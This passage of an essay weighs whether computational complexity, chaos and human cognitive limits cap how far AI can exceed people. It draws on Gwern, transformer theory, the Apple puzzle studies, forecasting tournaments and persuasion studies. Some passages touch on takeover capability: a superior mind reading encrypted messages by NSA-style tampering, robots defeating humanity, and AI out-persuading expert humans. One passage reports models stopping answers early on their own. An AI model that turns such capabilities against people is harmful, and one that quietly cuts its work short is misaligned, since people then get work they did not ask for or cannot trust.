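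Naam himself doesn't accept the shared-limits argument. In Gizmodo's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity*, he said he was completely convinced that smarter-than-human machines are possible in principle, but thought they were much harder to build than enthusiasts believe. In *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, Hertling (2014) praised the posts but compared the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, which depends on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

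### Gwern's eight steps

Gwern tried to write out the complete argument from computational complexity to the conclusion that AI will matter little. In his reconstruction, it has eight steps:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. Such tasks can only be solved when the problem is small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve problems only slightly larger than others can.
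4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards have only small consequences in the long term.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has only small consequences, all AIs together will too.
8. So AI will change little in the long term.

He accepts that the conclusion follows if the premises are true, but he considers each of the first five questionable or false.

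NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it rules out only a method that is fast, exact and reliable on every possible input. Most people need a method that works on the inputs they have. Programs have found the exact shortest route for travelling salesman problems with up to 85,900 cities, although the guaranteed method described above would be impractical for 60. The programs can do this because real maps contain a lot of structure that they can exploit.

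The same is true of satisfiability, another NP-hard problem. The task is to find values that meet every condition in a list, such as "A is true or B is false or C is true". Gwern cites a planning problem with 417,476 variables and 92.9 million conditions that a program solved within the time limits of a test. Companies routinely use such programs to check software and hardware.

Many tasks also don't require the best answer. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible. Programs now beat everyone at chess and Go, which are also computationally hard when the board can be any size. The programs don't play perfectly, but they make smaller mistakes than people do. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, mentioned both games himself, and they count against his suggestion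 that people who work on computationally hard problems need never fear for lack of work.

Scott Aaronson, whose argument for a common level of understanding appeared earlier, gives the same reason for thinking that P ≠ NP has no bearing on how humans compare with machines. In a passage that Gwern quotes, he writes that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly, because they would only need better rules of thumb than the imperfect ones we evolved.

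However, good approximations also support the view that minds stay close in ability. When a fast method comes close to the optimum, a better mind has little to gain on that task. If a logistics company already has a route within 0.05 percent of the best, no superintelligence can shorten it by more than that. The AI's advantage would have to come from tasks where today's answers are still poor, or from noticing that the company should be solving a different problem.

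### Faster hardware and small advantages

Complexity theory ignores constant factors by design, such as the fixed speedup from a faster chip. Gwern argues that careful programming and special hardware can speed up a calculation by several orders of magnitude, and that an AI could also acquire thousands or millions of times more computers. Both would let the AI handle inputs several times larger.

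This works well for polynomial problems but not for a true 2ⁿ search, where a million times more computing adds only about 20 items, as the table shows. An agent that could handle 60 items can then handle about 80, which is only slightly more. So the third step holds for problems where nobody can avoid an exponential search, and Gwern's case depends on how rare such problems are in practice.

His reply to the fourth and fifth steps doesn't depend on this. A slightly better answer can matter a lot in a competition. Shipping companies often have profit margins of only a few percent, so one that removed the last 1 or 2 percent of waste from its routes would have a major advantage over its rivals.

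Chess gives a clearer example. By 2016, Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, had reached a peak rating of about 2882, while the best program was rated 3358. If draws are ignored, the program should win about 94 percent of single games against him and about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. The advantage grows over a match because the stronger player can lose a game or two and still win, and a long career or a war involves far more than five contests.

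Gwern also uses animal brains to show that diminishing returns can coexist with enormous consequences. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, 284 times as many as a fly, but hardly anyone would say it is 284 times as intelligent. A human has about 86 billion, 113 times as many as a cat. Each additional neuron seems to have added less intelligence than the one before, yet humans have changed the planet far more than cats have. The comparison is rough, because neuron counts are a poor measure of intelligence and humans also depend on accumulated culture. Still, it shows that steeply diminishing returns alone don't keep species close in ability.

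The seventh step leaves out how many minds there could be. If engineers could run human-level minds on ordinary phones, there might be billions of these minds, and they would change the world even if none could solve a larger problem than a human can.

### When approximation is hard too

Defenders of the argument can answer that approximation doesn't always help. Theorists have proved that for some problems, even finding a mediocre answer is NP-hard. Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, stresses that P ≠ NP, if true, holds for every possible reasoner. A superintelligence may have better rules of thumb, but the problems remain as hard as before.

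The travelling salesman problem is hard even to approximate if the distances can be any numbers at all. Take a map of n towns where only some pairs are joined by a road. Deciding whether a tour can follow roads and visit every town once is NP-hard. Now give each pair joined by a road a distance of 1, and every other pair a distance of 1,000n. If a tour along roads exists, the shortest tour has length n. If none exists, every tour is longer than 1,000n. A program that always found a tour at most a thousand times as long as the shortest would therefore reveal whether a tour along roads exists, so guaranteeing an answer within a factor of a thousand is also NP-hard.

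On real maps, where a detour through another city is never shorter than going directly, this construction doesn't work, and simple methods guarantee a route at most 50 percent longer than the shortest. But for other natural problems, even improving on random guessing is hard. In satisfiability with three different variables per condition, setting each variable by a coin toss meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average. The Swedish computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above seven-eighths is NP-hard, even when all the conditions can be met at once. If P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee noticeably more than coin tossing achieves on average.

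These are still statements about the worst case, so they don't prevent programs from solving the large planning problems Gwern mentions. They matter most when somebody chooses hard cases on purpose, as in cryptography. A key of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If the only way to attack a cipher is to try every key, a computer that tried a billion billion per second would need about 11 trillion years. A mind a million times faster would still need 11 million years, and the defender could cancel that advantage by adding 20 digits to the key. Nobody has proved that real ciphers are this secure, but decades of attacks suggest that good ones come close.

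Breaking strong encryption may be the best example of a hard problem that protects the weak from the strong, but Gwern uses computer security to argue that it doesn't protect them. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the US National Security Agency rarely needed to defeat strong encryption. It intercepted computers in the post and added hidden hardware, tapped fibre-optic cables, stole keys and got weaknesses built into software. A superior mind could do the same, so being unable to break ciphers wouldn't stop it from reading other people's messages.

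### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Raye points out that better measurements extend a forecast only in proportion to the logarithm of their precision, so the precision needed grows exponentially with the length of the forecast.

For example, suppose a number between 0 and 1 doubles every day and loses anything before the decimal point. Starting from 0.3, it goes to 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, then back to 0.6. If the true starting value is 0.3001 but the forecaster's instrument shows 0.3, the error begins at 0.0001 and doubles every day. After five days it is 0.0032, which hardly matters. After twelve days, the forecast is 0.8 and the true value is about 0.21.

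If the instrument were a thousand times more precise, with an error of 0.0000001, the forecast would fail on day 22. An instrument a million times more precise than the original would delay the failure until day 32. A superintelligence with the same instrument would be wrong on the same day as a schoolchild, because the forecast only requires doubling a number, which both can do.

Weather is more complicated, but small errors in it also multiply. If they doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend a forecast by about 20 days. Raye expects similar limits for ecosystems and economies. He adds that quantum uncertainty ultimately limits how precise any measurement can be.

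This is one of the better arguments for shared limits, because more thinking can't replace missing data. But people are often far from the limit. Forecasters can be wrong because they have poor models or too little computing power, and a better mind could correct both. It could also place instruments where errors grow fastest.

A mind that can intervene in a process may not need to forecast it. Gwern borrows this idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Nobody can predict far ahead how an unattended bicycle will wobble, but a rider can keep it upright by making small corrections. The same approach works for a reactor or an aircraft. It would be much harder for the weather, because nobody yet has a way to steer it.

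Raye's essay gives another case in which thinking can't replace evidence. The same observations sometimes fit several causal explanations. If people who take a certain vitamin live longer, the vitamin may help them, or healthier people may be more likely to buy it. The need for experiments to distinguish such explanations is another research bottleneck. Even so, Raye expects that better use of the information-processing resources already on Earth could produce "absurd amounts of knowledge".

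### What a transformer can compute

Theorists have also worked out limits for today's AI systems in particular. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, which passes the tokens of a text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time, which makes transformers quick to train. This design also limits a model to the same number of sequential steps before it writes its next token, whether the question has ten words or ten thousand.

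In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a model that has to answer immediately, and whose internal numbers have limited precision, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, using components that check whether most of their inputs are 1. Most theorists believe that many problems in P lie outside this class.

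For example, suppose someone rearranges five cups repeatedly, and a model has to work out where each cup ends up. A person follows the cups one rearrangement at a time. If the usual conjectures are right, no single transformer can answer correctly for sequences of every length without writing anything down. The problem is easy by ordinary standards, but each step depends on the one before, and the transformer has too few layers to take the steps of a long sequence in order.

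Models can get around this by writing out their reasoning. Because each new token depends on the earlier ones, a model can record where the cups are after each rearrangement and continue from there. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can follow the cups if the number of written steps can grow in proportion to the length of the input. They also showed that if the number of steps can grow polynomially, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems in P.

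The written steps therefore do for a transformer roughly what Egan's notebook was meant to do for a human. The transformer still has the same limits as other computers, so it can't solve NP-hard problems in a polynomial number of steps unless P = NP. But these theorems show only that suitable weights exist. Training might not find them, and a real model can make a mistake on any step.

### The Apple puzzles

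In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested how well models handle such chains in practice, using four puzzles whose size they could control. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need at least 31 moves and 10 need at least 1,023. The other three puzzles involved swapping coloured checkers, rearranging blocks and taking pairs of people across a river.

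The team compared reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, with versions of the same models that answer more directly. They ran each model 25 times on each puzzle size. On small puzzles, the direct versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both got almost nothing right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini all followed this pattern. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

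The models failed at about the same puzzle size even when they were given the solution method and only had to carry out the steps. Puzzles that took more moves also weren't always harder for them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost perfectly solved the Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the model had seen few large river-crossing puzzles during training.

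Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the design of the experiments caused most of the apparent collapse. The worst flaw was that the study counted it as a failure of reasoning when models did not solve the river puzzle for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, which has no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticised the unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen's other main objection was that large Hanoi puzzles require very long answers. At ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows only 12 or 13 disks. Some models wrote that they were stopping early to keep the answer short.

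Lawsen then asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models did this very accurately, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. He admitted that he had run too few trials for strong statistics.

Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible river puzzles and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept their main conclusion, because models had usually failed long before they reached the token limit. With 8 disks, which take 255 moves, the first mistake came after about 40 moves. Lawsen also acknowledged that most models failed well before the limit, but he thought they were choosing to stop, which doesn't explain an illegal move in the middle of an answer.

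Simple slips explain part of the pattern. If a model has a 99.99 percent chance of getting each token right and never corrects itself, it has less than a 37 percent chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error. Lawsen gives this calculation but objects that models can notice their limits and change their approach. When Shojaee and colleagues removed the effect of random choices by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely next token, it failed slightly earlier on the Tower of Hanoi.

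They also rejected the use of programs, since they wanted to measure reasoning and a student can use software to integrate without understanding integration. This is fair for their purpose, but for comparing capabilities, a model that writes a short program has solved the puzzle. In any case, a simple rule gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi, so the puzzle isn't hard in the sense of NP-hardness, though its answer is long. A patient child could follow the rule, so the models' failures had nothing to do with limits that all minds share.

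### How accuracy falls as problems grow

The models in the Apple study date from early 2025 or before, and researchers have since measured the decline more closely. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five related models on four easy tasks, such as adding a list of numbers or checking whether brackets match. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The team generated 100 problems for each task and size, with up to 500 items in each problem.

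They found that the probability p of a correct answer falls roughly exponentially with the number of items n:

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the accuracy on the smallest imaginable problem, and p∞ is the accuracy that remains on very large ones, for example through lucky guesses. The larger ν is, the more slowly accuracy falls. It was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. If both started at 100 percent accuracy and never guessed correctly, the small model would add 100 numbers correctly about 2 percent of the time and the large one about 76 percent.

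Doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by about 1.61, so larger models improved with diminishing returns. They didn't use tokens noticeably more efficiently. Still, a model about 47 times larger could handle lists about 14 times longer, far more than the few extra items an exponential search would allow. All five models were older and smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

Other results show that the decline can be slow. In *PRIME* (2026), average accuracy on a board puzzle fell from 97.7 percent at size 4 to 79.4 percent at size 12, with carefully chosen prompts. Larger models generally did better, but in 12 of 21 pairs, each model beat the other at some sizes. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports an even slower decline on a simple task that requires long chains of steps. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning and GPT-5-mini had a maximum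 error rate of about 1 percent with 144 items.

Pencil puzzles, such as sudoku, are a harder test because many of them are NP-hard when the grid can be any size. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27.3 percent of the puzzles when it reasoned and then gave a single answer. On a set of 84 puzzles, its score rose from 28.6 to 33.3 percent when it could repeatedly check and correct its work. Without extended reasoning, it solved almost none in a single answer but 30 percent when it could check its moves. Checking a move is much easier than finding the solution, as expected for problems in NP, and a model that can check repeatedly can correct some of its mistakes.

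In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the twelve best models all became less accurate as logic problems grew. Gemini 3.1 stayed almost perfect even on the longer problems, with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 somewhat behind, but most of the others, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4, already did badly on very small ones. The accuracy measure is conditional, so overall success rates may be lower. All twelve models were given the same problems, so the computational complexity of those problems cannot explain why some models did so much better than others.

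## How much room there is above human thinking

Step 5 of the shared-limits argument would be easier to defend if people already thought roughly as well as any mind could with the same data and computing power. Theorists have defined the best possible mind precisely, but how far people fall short of it is mostly an empirical question.

### Hutter's upper bound

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter describes a formal upper limit on intelligence in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything an agent can observe, act on and get rewards from, such as a chess game or a stock market. Each agent π gets a score, which adds up its results in every environment μ that a computer could simulate:

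Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the agent's expected score in that environment, from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra digit halves the environment's weight, so one whose program is ten digits longer counts 1/1,024 as much. The total lies between 0 and 1.

The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It considers every program that fits what it has observed and gives more weight to the shorter ones. If it has seen 01010101, for example, a program that repeats 01 forever gets more weight than a longer one that prints those eight digits and then switches to 1s. AIXI then chooses the action that brings the most reward on average over all these programs. No computer can run it, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general way to tell which ones ever produce output.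 Real agents can approach its score but not reach it. The scores also depend on which programming language the theorist uses to measure length, and the theory has no rule for choosing one.

As with the speed of light, knowing that this ceiling exists doesn't tell us how close anyone is to it. Many children reach the ceiling in tic-tac-toe by playing perfectly, and no superintelligence could do better. Chess has a ceiling too, because a player who could look ahead to the end of every possible game would never make a mistake. Nobody can search that far, so chess players can keep improving without ever playing perfectly.

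Hutter leaves open where humans are on his scale. He considers that we might already be near the top, since behaviour that looks irrational sometimes makes sense once we know what the person wanted. He writes, "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either". If it were true, an AI with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people, but they could still understand it by recording what it did and following it in slow motion, much as Egan imagined. But Hutter sees no good reason to think humans are near the top even of what biology allows.

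He also separates intelligence from speed. A mind that speeds up while the world around it does not has more time to think about each observation, so it should make better decisions. But there may be a limit to how much any mind can learn from limited information.

How close two abilities are depends on the scale. If two chess programs score 0.99 and 0.999, where 1 is perfect play, they differ by less than one percent. Hutter points out that one could instead measure intelligence as 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score. The programs would then score 100 and 1,000, and perfect play would be infinite. He finds the original scale more natural, but adds that a tiny lead on it might still decide which of two competing agents survives.

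The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point about reliability in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). A system that gets 99 percent of tasks right makes a mistake about once in 100 tasks, while one that gets 99.9 percent right makes a mistake about once in 1,000. The two get nearly the same test score, but only the second is much use for a 500-step job that nobody checks.

Ord also warns against assuming that AI would keep improving until it reached the limits of intelligence. The best possible neural network might perform far worse than the best possible system with the same computing power. Training data leave out a lot of what people know but never put into words. An AI that improves itself might also get stuck because of flaws in its original design. Any of these limits could keep machines far below the highest possible intelligence, but there is no obvious reason for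 any of them to be at the human level.

### What evolution selected for

The most general argument that humans are near the top in thinking ability is that people seem able to learn almost anything, from calculus to flying aircraft, with the help of pen and paper. On this view, humans are universal learners, and a different mind could be faster or have more memory but couldn't be a better kind of learner.

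Even if people can learn to understand anything, they may not learn efficiently. One universal learner might need a thousand times as many examples as another to reach the same conclusion, or take a century to notice a pattern that the other would see in an afternoon.

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker accepts that IQ tests measure something real about differences between people, but he doesn't think anyone can extrapolate from it to a superintelligence. He compares general intelligence to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a powerful engine may tend to have a good sound system too, but nobody can learn from the rating how engines work or how to build a supervehicle. He also points out that simple programs have beaten people at parts of IQ tests since the 1970s, but this hasn't helped anyone cure cancer.

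This is a good reason not to treat intelligence as a dial that an engineer can turn up, but it doesn't show that humans are close to the best possible at any particular kind of thinking. *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson's reply, lists constraints on the brain that have nothing to do with the limits of computation. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, a person has to be able to carry their head around, and the body can spare only so much energy for the brain. Evolution also didn't select for skill at algebraic number theory. It would be surprising if a brain that evolved under those conditions were close to the best that physics allows.

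The history of civilisation also suggests that there is room above human thinking. Humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have built a civilisation. People 20,000 years ago probably had much the same mental abilities as people today, and their descendants invented farming, writing and science without first evolving better brains.

A species that is just capable of science could still be close to the upper limit of thinking ability, but that would be a coincidence, and the shared-limits argument doesn't explain it.

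### The range among people

If all human minds were close to a limit, they should also be close to one another. Yudkowsky argues that they are, in the sense that the difference between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the immense difference between a mouse and a chimpanzee. If so, an AI that improved steadily would pass through the human range very quickly.

Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* contrasts this with AI researcher Katja Grace's finding that chess programs took about fifty years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. Go programs also improved gradually for most of their history. The human range is wide when measured by the engineering it took to cross it.

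People also differ widely in forecasting ability. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters, the most accurate people in large forecasting studies, could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

Grace attributes such differences to the new harmful mutations that every generation inherits. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, however hard the machine was to design. If she is right, the wide range shows how far many people fall below a brain in perfect working order. The average person is then unlikely to be near the limit, but the best thinkers still could be.

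Slate Star Codex offers another explanation. Suppose a child has a powerful computer that her parents have locked to run only the building game Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks. It will be extremely slow, no matter how fast the computer is. Brains may have a similar problem with chess and arithmetic. They do a lot of fast computing whenever someone catches a ball, yet most people can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads. Good chess players might be able to use more of their brain's power for the game than bad players can.

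That would leave a lot of room above human thinking, because a mind with the same computing power could use all of it for mathematics. But according to the blog, a problem with this explanation is that people differ widely in how well they drive, even though driving depends on seeing and moving, which brains evolved to do.

The physicist Stephen Hsu has calculated that genetic engineering could in theory produce people a hundred standard deviations above the average, with an IQ of about 1,000. The estimate assumes that the effects of many genes would keep adding up far beyond the observed range, so it is weak evidence about real brains. But it does suggest that nobody has yet seen the best combination of the genes people already have.

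### Forecasting, persuasion and irreducible error

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most specific case that humans are near the limit. They accept that AI far surpasses people at chess, but think few real-world tasks are like chess. They argue that people are already close to the best possible performance in many tasks, where most of the remaining error is "irreducible" because the events themselves are partly random. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

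The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, makes the idea of irreducible error precise. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has probability p and someone forecasts f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

No forecaster can reduce the p(1 − p) part of the score. For an event with a probability of 30 percent, that part is 0.21. Somebody who forecasts 40 percent can expect a score of 0.22, so even a perfect forecaster would do only 0.01 better.

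But the irreducible part depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose half of these events have a probability of 10 percent and half have a probability of 50 percent, and a better forecaster can tell which are which. That forecaster's expected score is the average of 0.09 and 0.25, or 0.17. The floor of 0.21 applies only to forecasters who can't tell the two groups apart. We could know that human error is irreducible only if we knew that no available evidence could separate the cases further.

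The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a similar argument in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group, which expects AI to improve much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do, agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees "no reason to place this at the human level". It doesn't think there is a single human level, since the best forecaster in a village will usually lose to the best in a city, who will lose to the best in the world. Someone looking for the limit in 1980 would have put it at the level of professional pundits, and in 2010 at the level of individual superforecasters. Teams of superforecasters and better ways of combining their forecasts later did better. The group also argues that our ancestors didn't need the most accurate forecasts possible to survive.

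This history is a good reason to doubt that today's record is the limit, but it doesn't show how much room is left. Sprinters also keep breaking records, usually by a few hundredths of a second. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and may be closer to its theoretical maximum than, say, energy generation.

The two sides also disagree about how much data a mind needs. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because developers could expand their tests only as fast as safety allowed. The AI Futures Project answers that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so no law of nature makes learning to drive slow. But teenagers have already spent years learning how objects and people move, so the comparison is less clear than it looks. If it does show that people need less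 data than today's AI systems, that favours human brains, but it isn't evidence that no mind could need even less.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that intelligence isn't a single quantity that we can rank species by. The AI Futures Project replies that size isn't a single quantity either. People can argue about whether a long, thin snake is larger than a human, but everyone agrees that a jumbo jet is.

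### Chess and Go

Chess shows how much room there can be above the best humans. In the 2016 ratings quoted earlier, the best program was 476 Elo points above Magnus Carlsen's peak. Ord explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. Every 400 points multiply that strength by ten, so by that measure the program was about fifteen times as strong as Carlsen.

The choice of scale also affects how people describe progress. Some papers stress that chess programs improve only linearly, which is correct when improvement is measured in Elo points. It is also correct to call this growth exponential, because a program that gained 40 points every year would improve its odds against a fixed opponent tenfold every decade.

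A commenter on Slate Star Codex explained why the gains need so much computing. Early programs examined every sequence of moves up to a certain depth. Each extra move multiplies the work, so depth grows only linearly as computing grows exponentially. Human masters can't search nearly as far, but they waste much less time on hopeless moves.

Later programs learned to be selective as well. Commenters on the same post said that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first ran on about 1,200 processors and 170 graphics chips, while the later version that beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie ran on a single machine. Another commenter said that a phone can run a chess program that beats Carlsen. A phone performs far fewer operations per second than the 10^15 commonly attributed to the brain, so at chess, at least, humans play far below what a mind could achieve with their computing power.

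Chess suits computers unusually well because the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore accept all these results. Forecasting is a better test of their view, because they chose it themselves.

### The Metaculus Cup

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament where people and AI systems answer the same questions about future events. Topics in the summer of 2026 included the price of oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centre construction. Forecasters can update their answers, and those who stay closest to the truth for longest get the most points.

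People took the top two places in the spring tournament, and a system from the startup Preseen came third. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Metaculus users gave a bot only a 15 percent chance of winning the summer tournament. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants when it ended on 5 September, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports the top two finishes. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

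The result doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. Luck matters a lot in a single tournament, the questions covered only about four months, and the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Their prediction was also about trained humans, particularly in teams. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, still ranked Metaculus's professional forecasters above individual bots. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would pass the professionals by mid-2027. In July, Astral Codex Ten estimated that the best bots were at about 31 points on Metaculus's scale and the professionals at 36, and that the gap would close in about six months.

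Other comparisons are just as contested. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses a test that regularly gives AI systems new questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving and have faced different questions since. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells the forecasts of human superforecasters.

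Even clear parity would be compatible with the prediction that AI won't go far beyond people. Astral Codex Ten calls forecasting "a great test case" for this reason. If AI reaches the level of the best humans and then stops improving, there may be something special about that level. If it keeps improving, people should expect the same in other skills. According to the blog, a year will give a good idea of the answer and two years should settle it.

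One result suggests there may not be much room. For some questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any of 527 forecasters had done better than this price. Of those with enough results to test, 442 did worse, and none did better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. That correction makes the test very strict, so it could easily miss a small real advantage, but a mind far above the human level should still have passed.

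Results from prediction markets suggest the opposite. One of Preseen's developers used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American market. Many people have tried this, and his result is extreme. But he told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat it, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money. It may have profited mainly from prices that few skilled people had thought worth checking.

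That fits the view of a forecaster who works with Preseen, whose *Tetlock Among the Machines* in Telling the Future argues that AI's main advantage is speed and capacity. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board for one question, and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels for another. A human forecaster would normally have to guess rather than do all this research. The author doesn't think the systems are close to their ceiling, partly because some of their faults, such as being unable to read certain web pages, are easy to fix.

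AI still seems weaker at conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if a particular party wins an election. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems did significantly worse on these about a year earlier, and experts at the Forecasting Research Institute still think top superforecasters are better at them. Nobody has yet been able to test how well AI predicts events decades away.

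### Persuasion, mathematics and research

The persuasion half of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has fared worse. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A difference that large shouldn't have been possible if human persuaders were close to the limit.

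Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that their prediction was only about persuading people to act against their own interests. Donating costs money, but many donors are glad they gave, so it isn't clearly against their interests. Persuading someone to hand over a password or vote for a policy that would ruin them could be much harder, because people have good reasons to resist.

AI systems have begun to solve open problems in mathematics. Tetlock Among the Machines gives this as one reason its author stopped doubting that language models could produce new insights. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the company said that results without such proofs could contain errors. The number of manuscripts doesn't show how hard the problems were, because a problem may have stayed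 open either because it was too hard for everyone who tried it or because few people tried.

Kirgis and colleagues got a very different result with less clearly defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The original authors rejected both of the resulting studies, and repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to measure anything precisely, and researchers may be especially critical of other people's answers to their own questions. But the agents did all the engineering, so programming ability clearly wasn't what held them back.

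Ord suggests that AI might be so uneven because much of its recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer. A proof is right or wrong and a chess game ends in a result, but no program can reliably check whether a research project was worth doing. Performance might level off in fields where results are hard to check, even if computing power were unlimited. If so, the limit would come from the way developers train these systems, and human researchers would stay ahead while still far below the best possible performance.

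### People with tools

Defenders of the shared-limits argument can reply that the comparison should be with people who use software tools, which is how one LessWrong commenter read Egan. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the important question is how much power people have to change their environment, which technology has long been increasing.

For years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a person working with a computer could beat either a person or a computer alone, because human players could still see things that programs missed. Forecasters now work in a similar way. One at the British startup Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he treats the company's AI as another professional who helps him improve his predictions.

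People can struggle to keep pace with AI systems even when the systems' answers are no better than their own. Astral Codex Ten asked an AI system from the startup FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system answered 7 percent, citing 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. Preseen's system estimated 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10 percent. The answers were about equally good, as far as anyone can tell before 2040. But a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. For $10,000, FutureSearch's system could answer 1,250 such questions, and a person who spent an hour checking each answer would need about 31 working weeks.

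That person can check a small sample and trust the rest, or check everything and lose most of the speed. People still contribute things the software can't get on its own, such as information from a conversation or a visit. But where people add little, the software does most of the thinking, and the gap that matters is between people who have it and people who don't.

### The best human level in every field

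A digital mind could be far more capable than any one human without exceeding the best humans at anything. It could match the best lawyer at law, the best chemist at chemistry and the best programmer at programming. It would then score higher than any human on Hutter's measure, which counts results in every environment, even if each field had someone who could equal it. Hutter gives Deep Blue as an example of the opposite case, since it was perhaps the best chess player on Earth but could do nothing else.

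No human comes close to reaching the top level in many fields. Suppose one person in a thousand has the talent to reach the top level in a given field, and talents in different fields are unrelated. Among eight billion people, about 8,000 would have the talent for two particular fields, eight would have it for three, and probably nobody would have it for four. In reality, talents tend to go together, so there would be more such people. But they would also need time to train, and at ten years per field, five fields would take fifty years.

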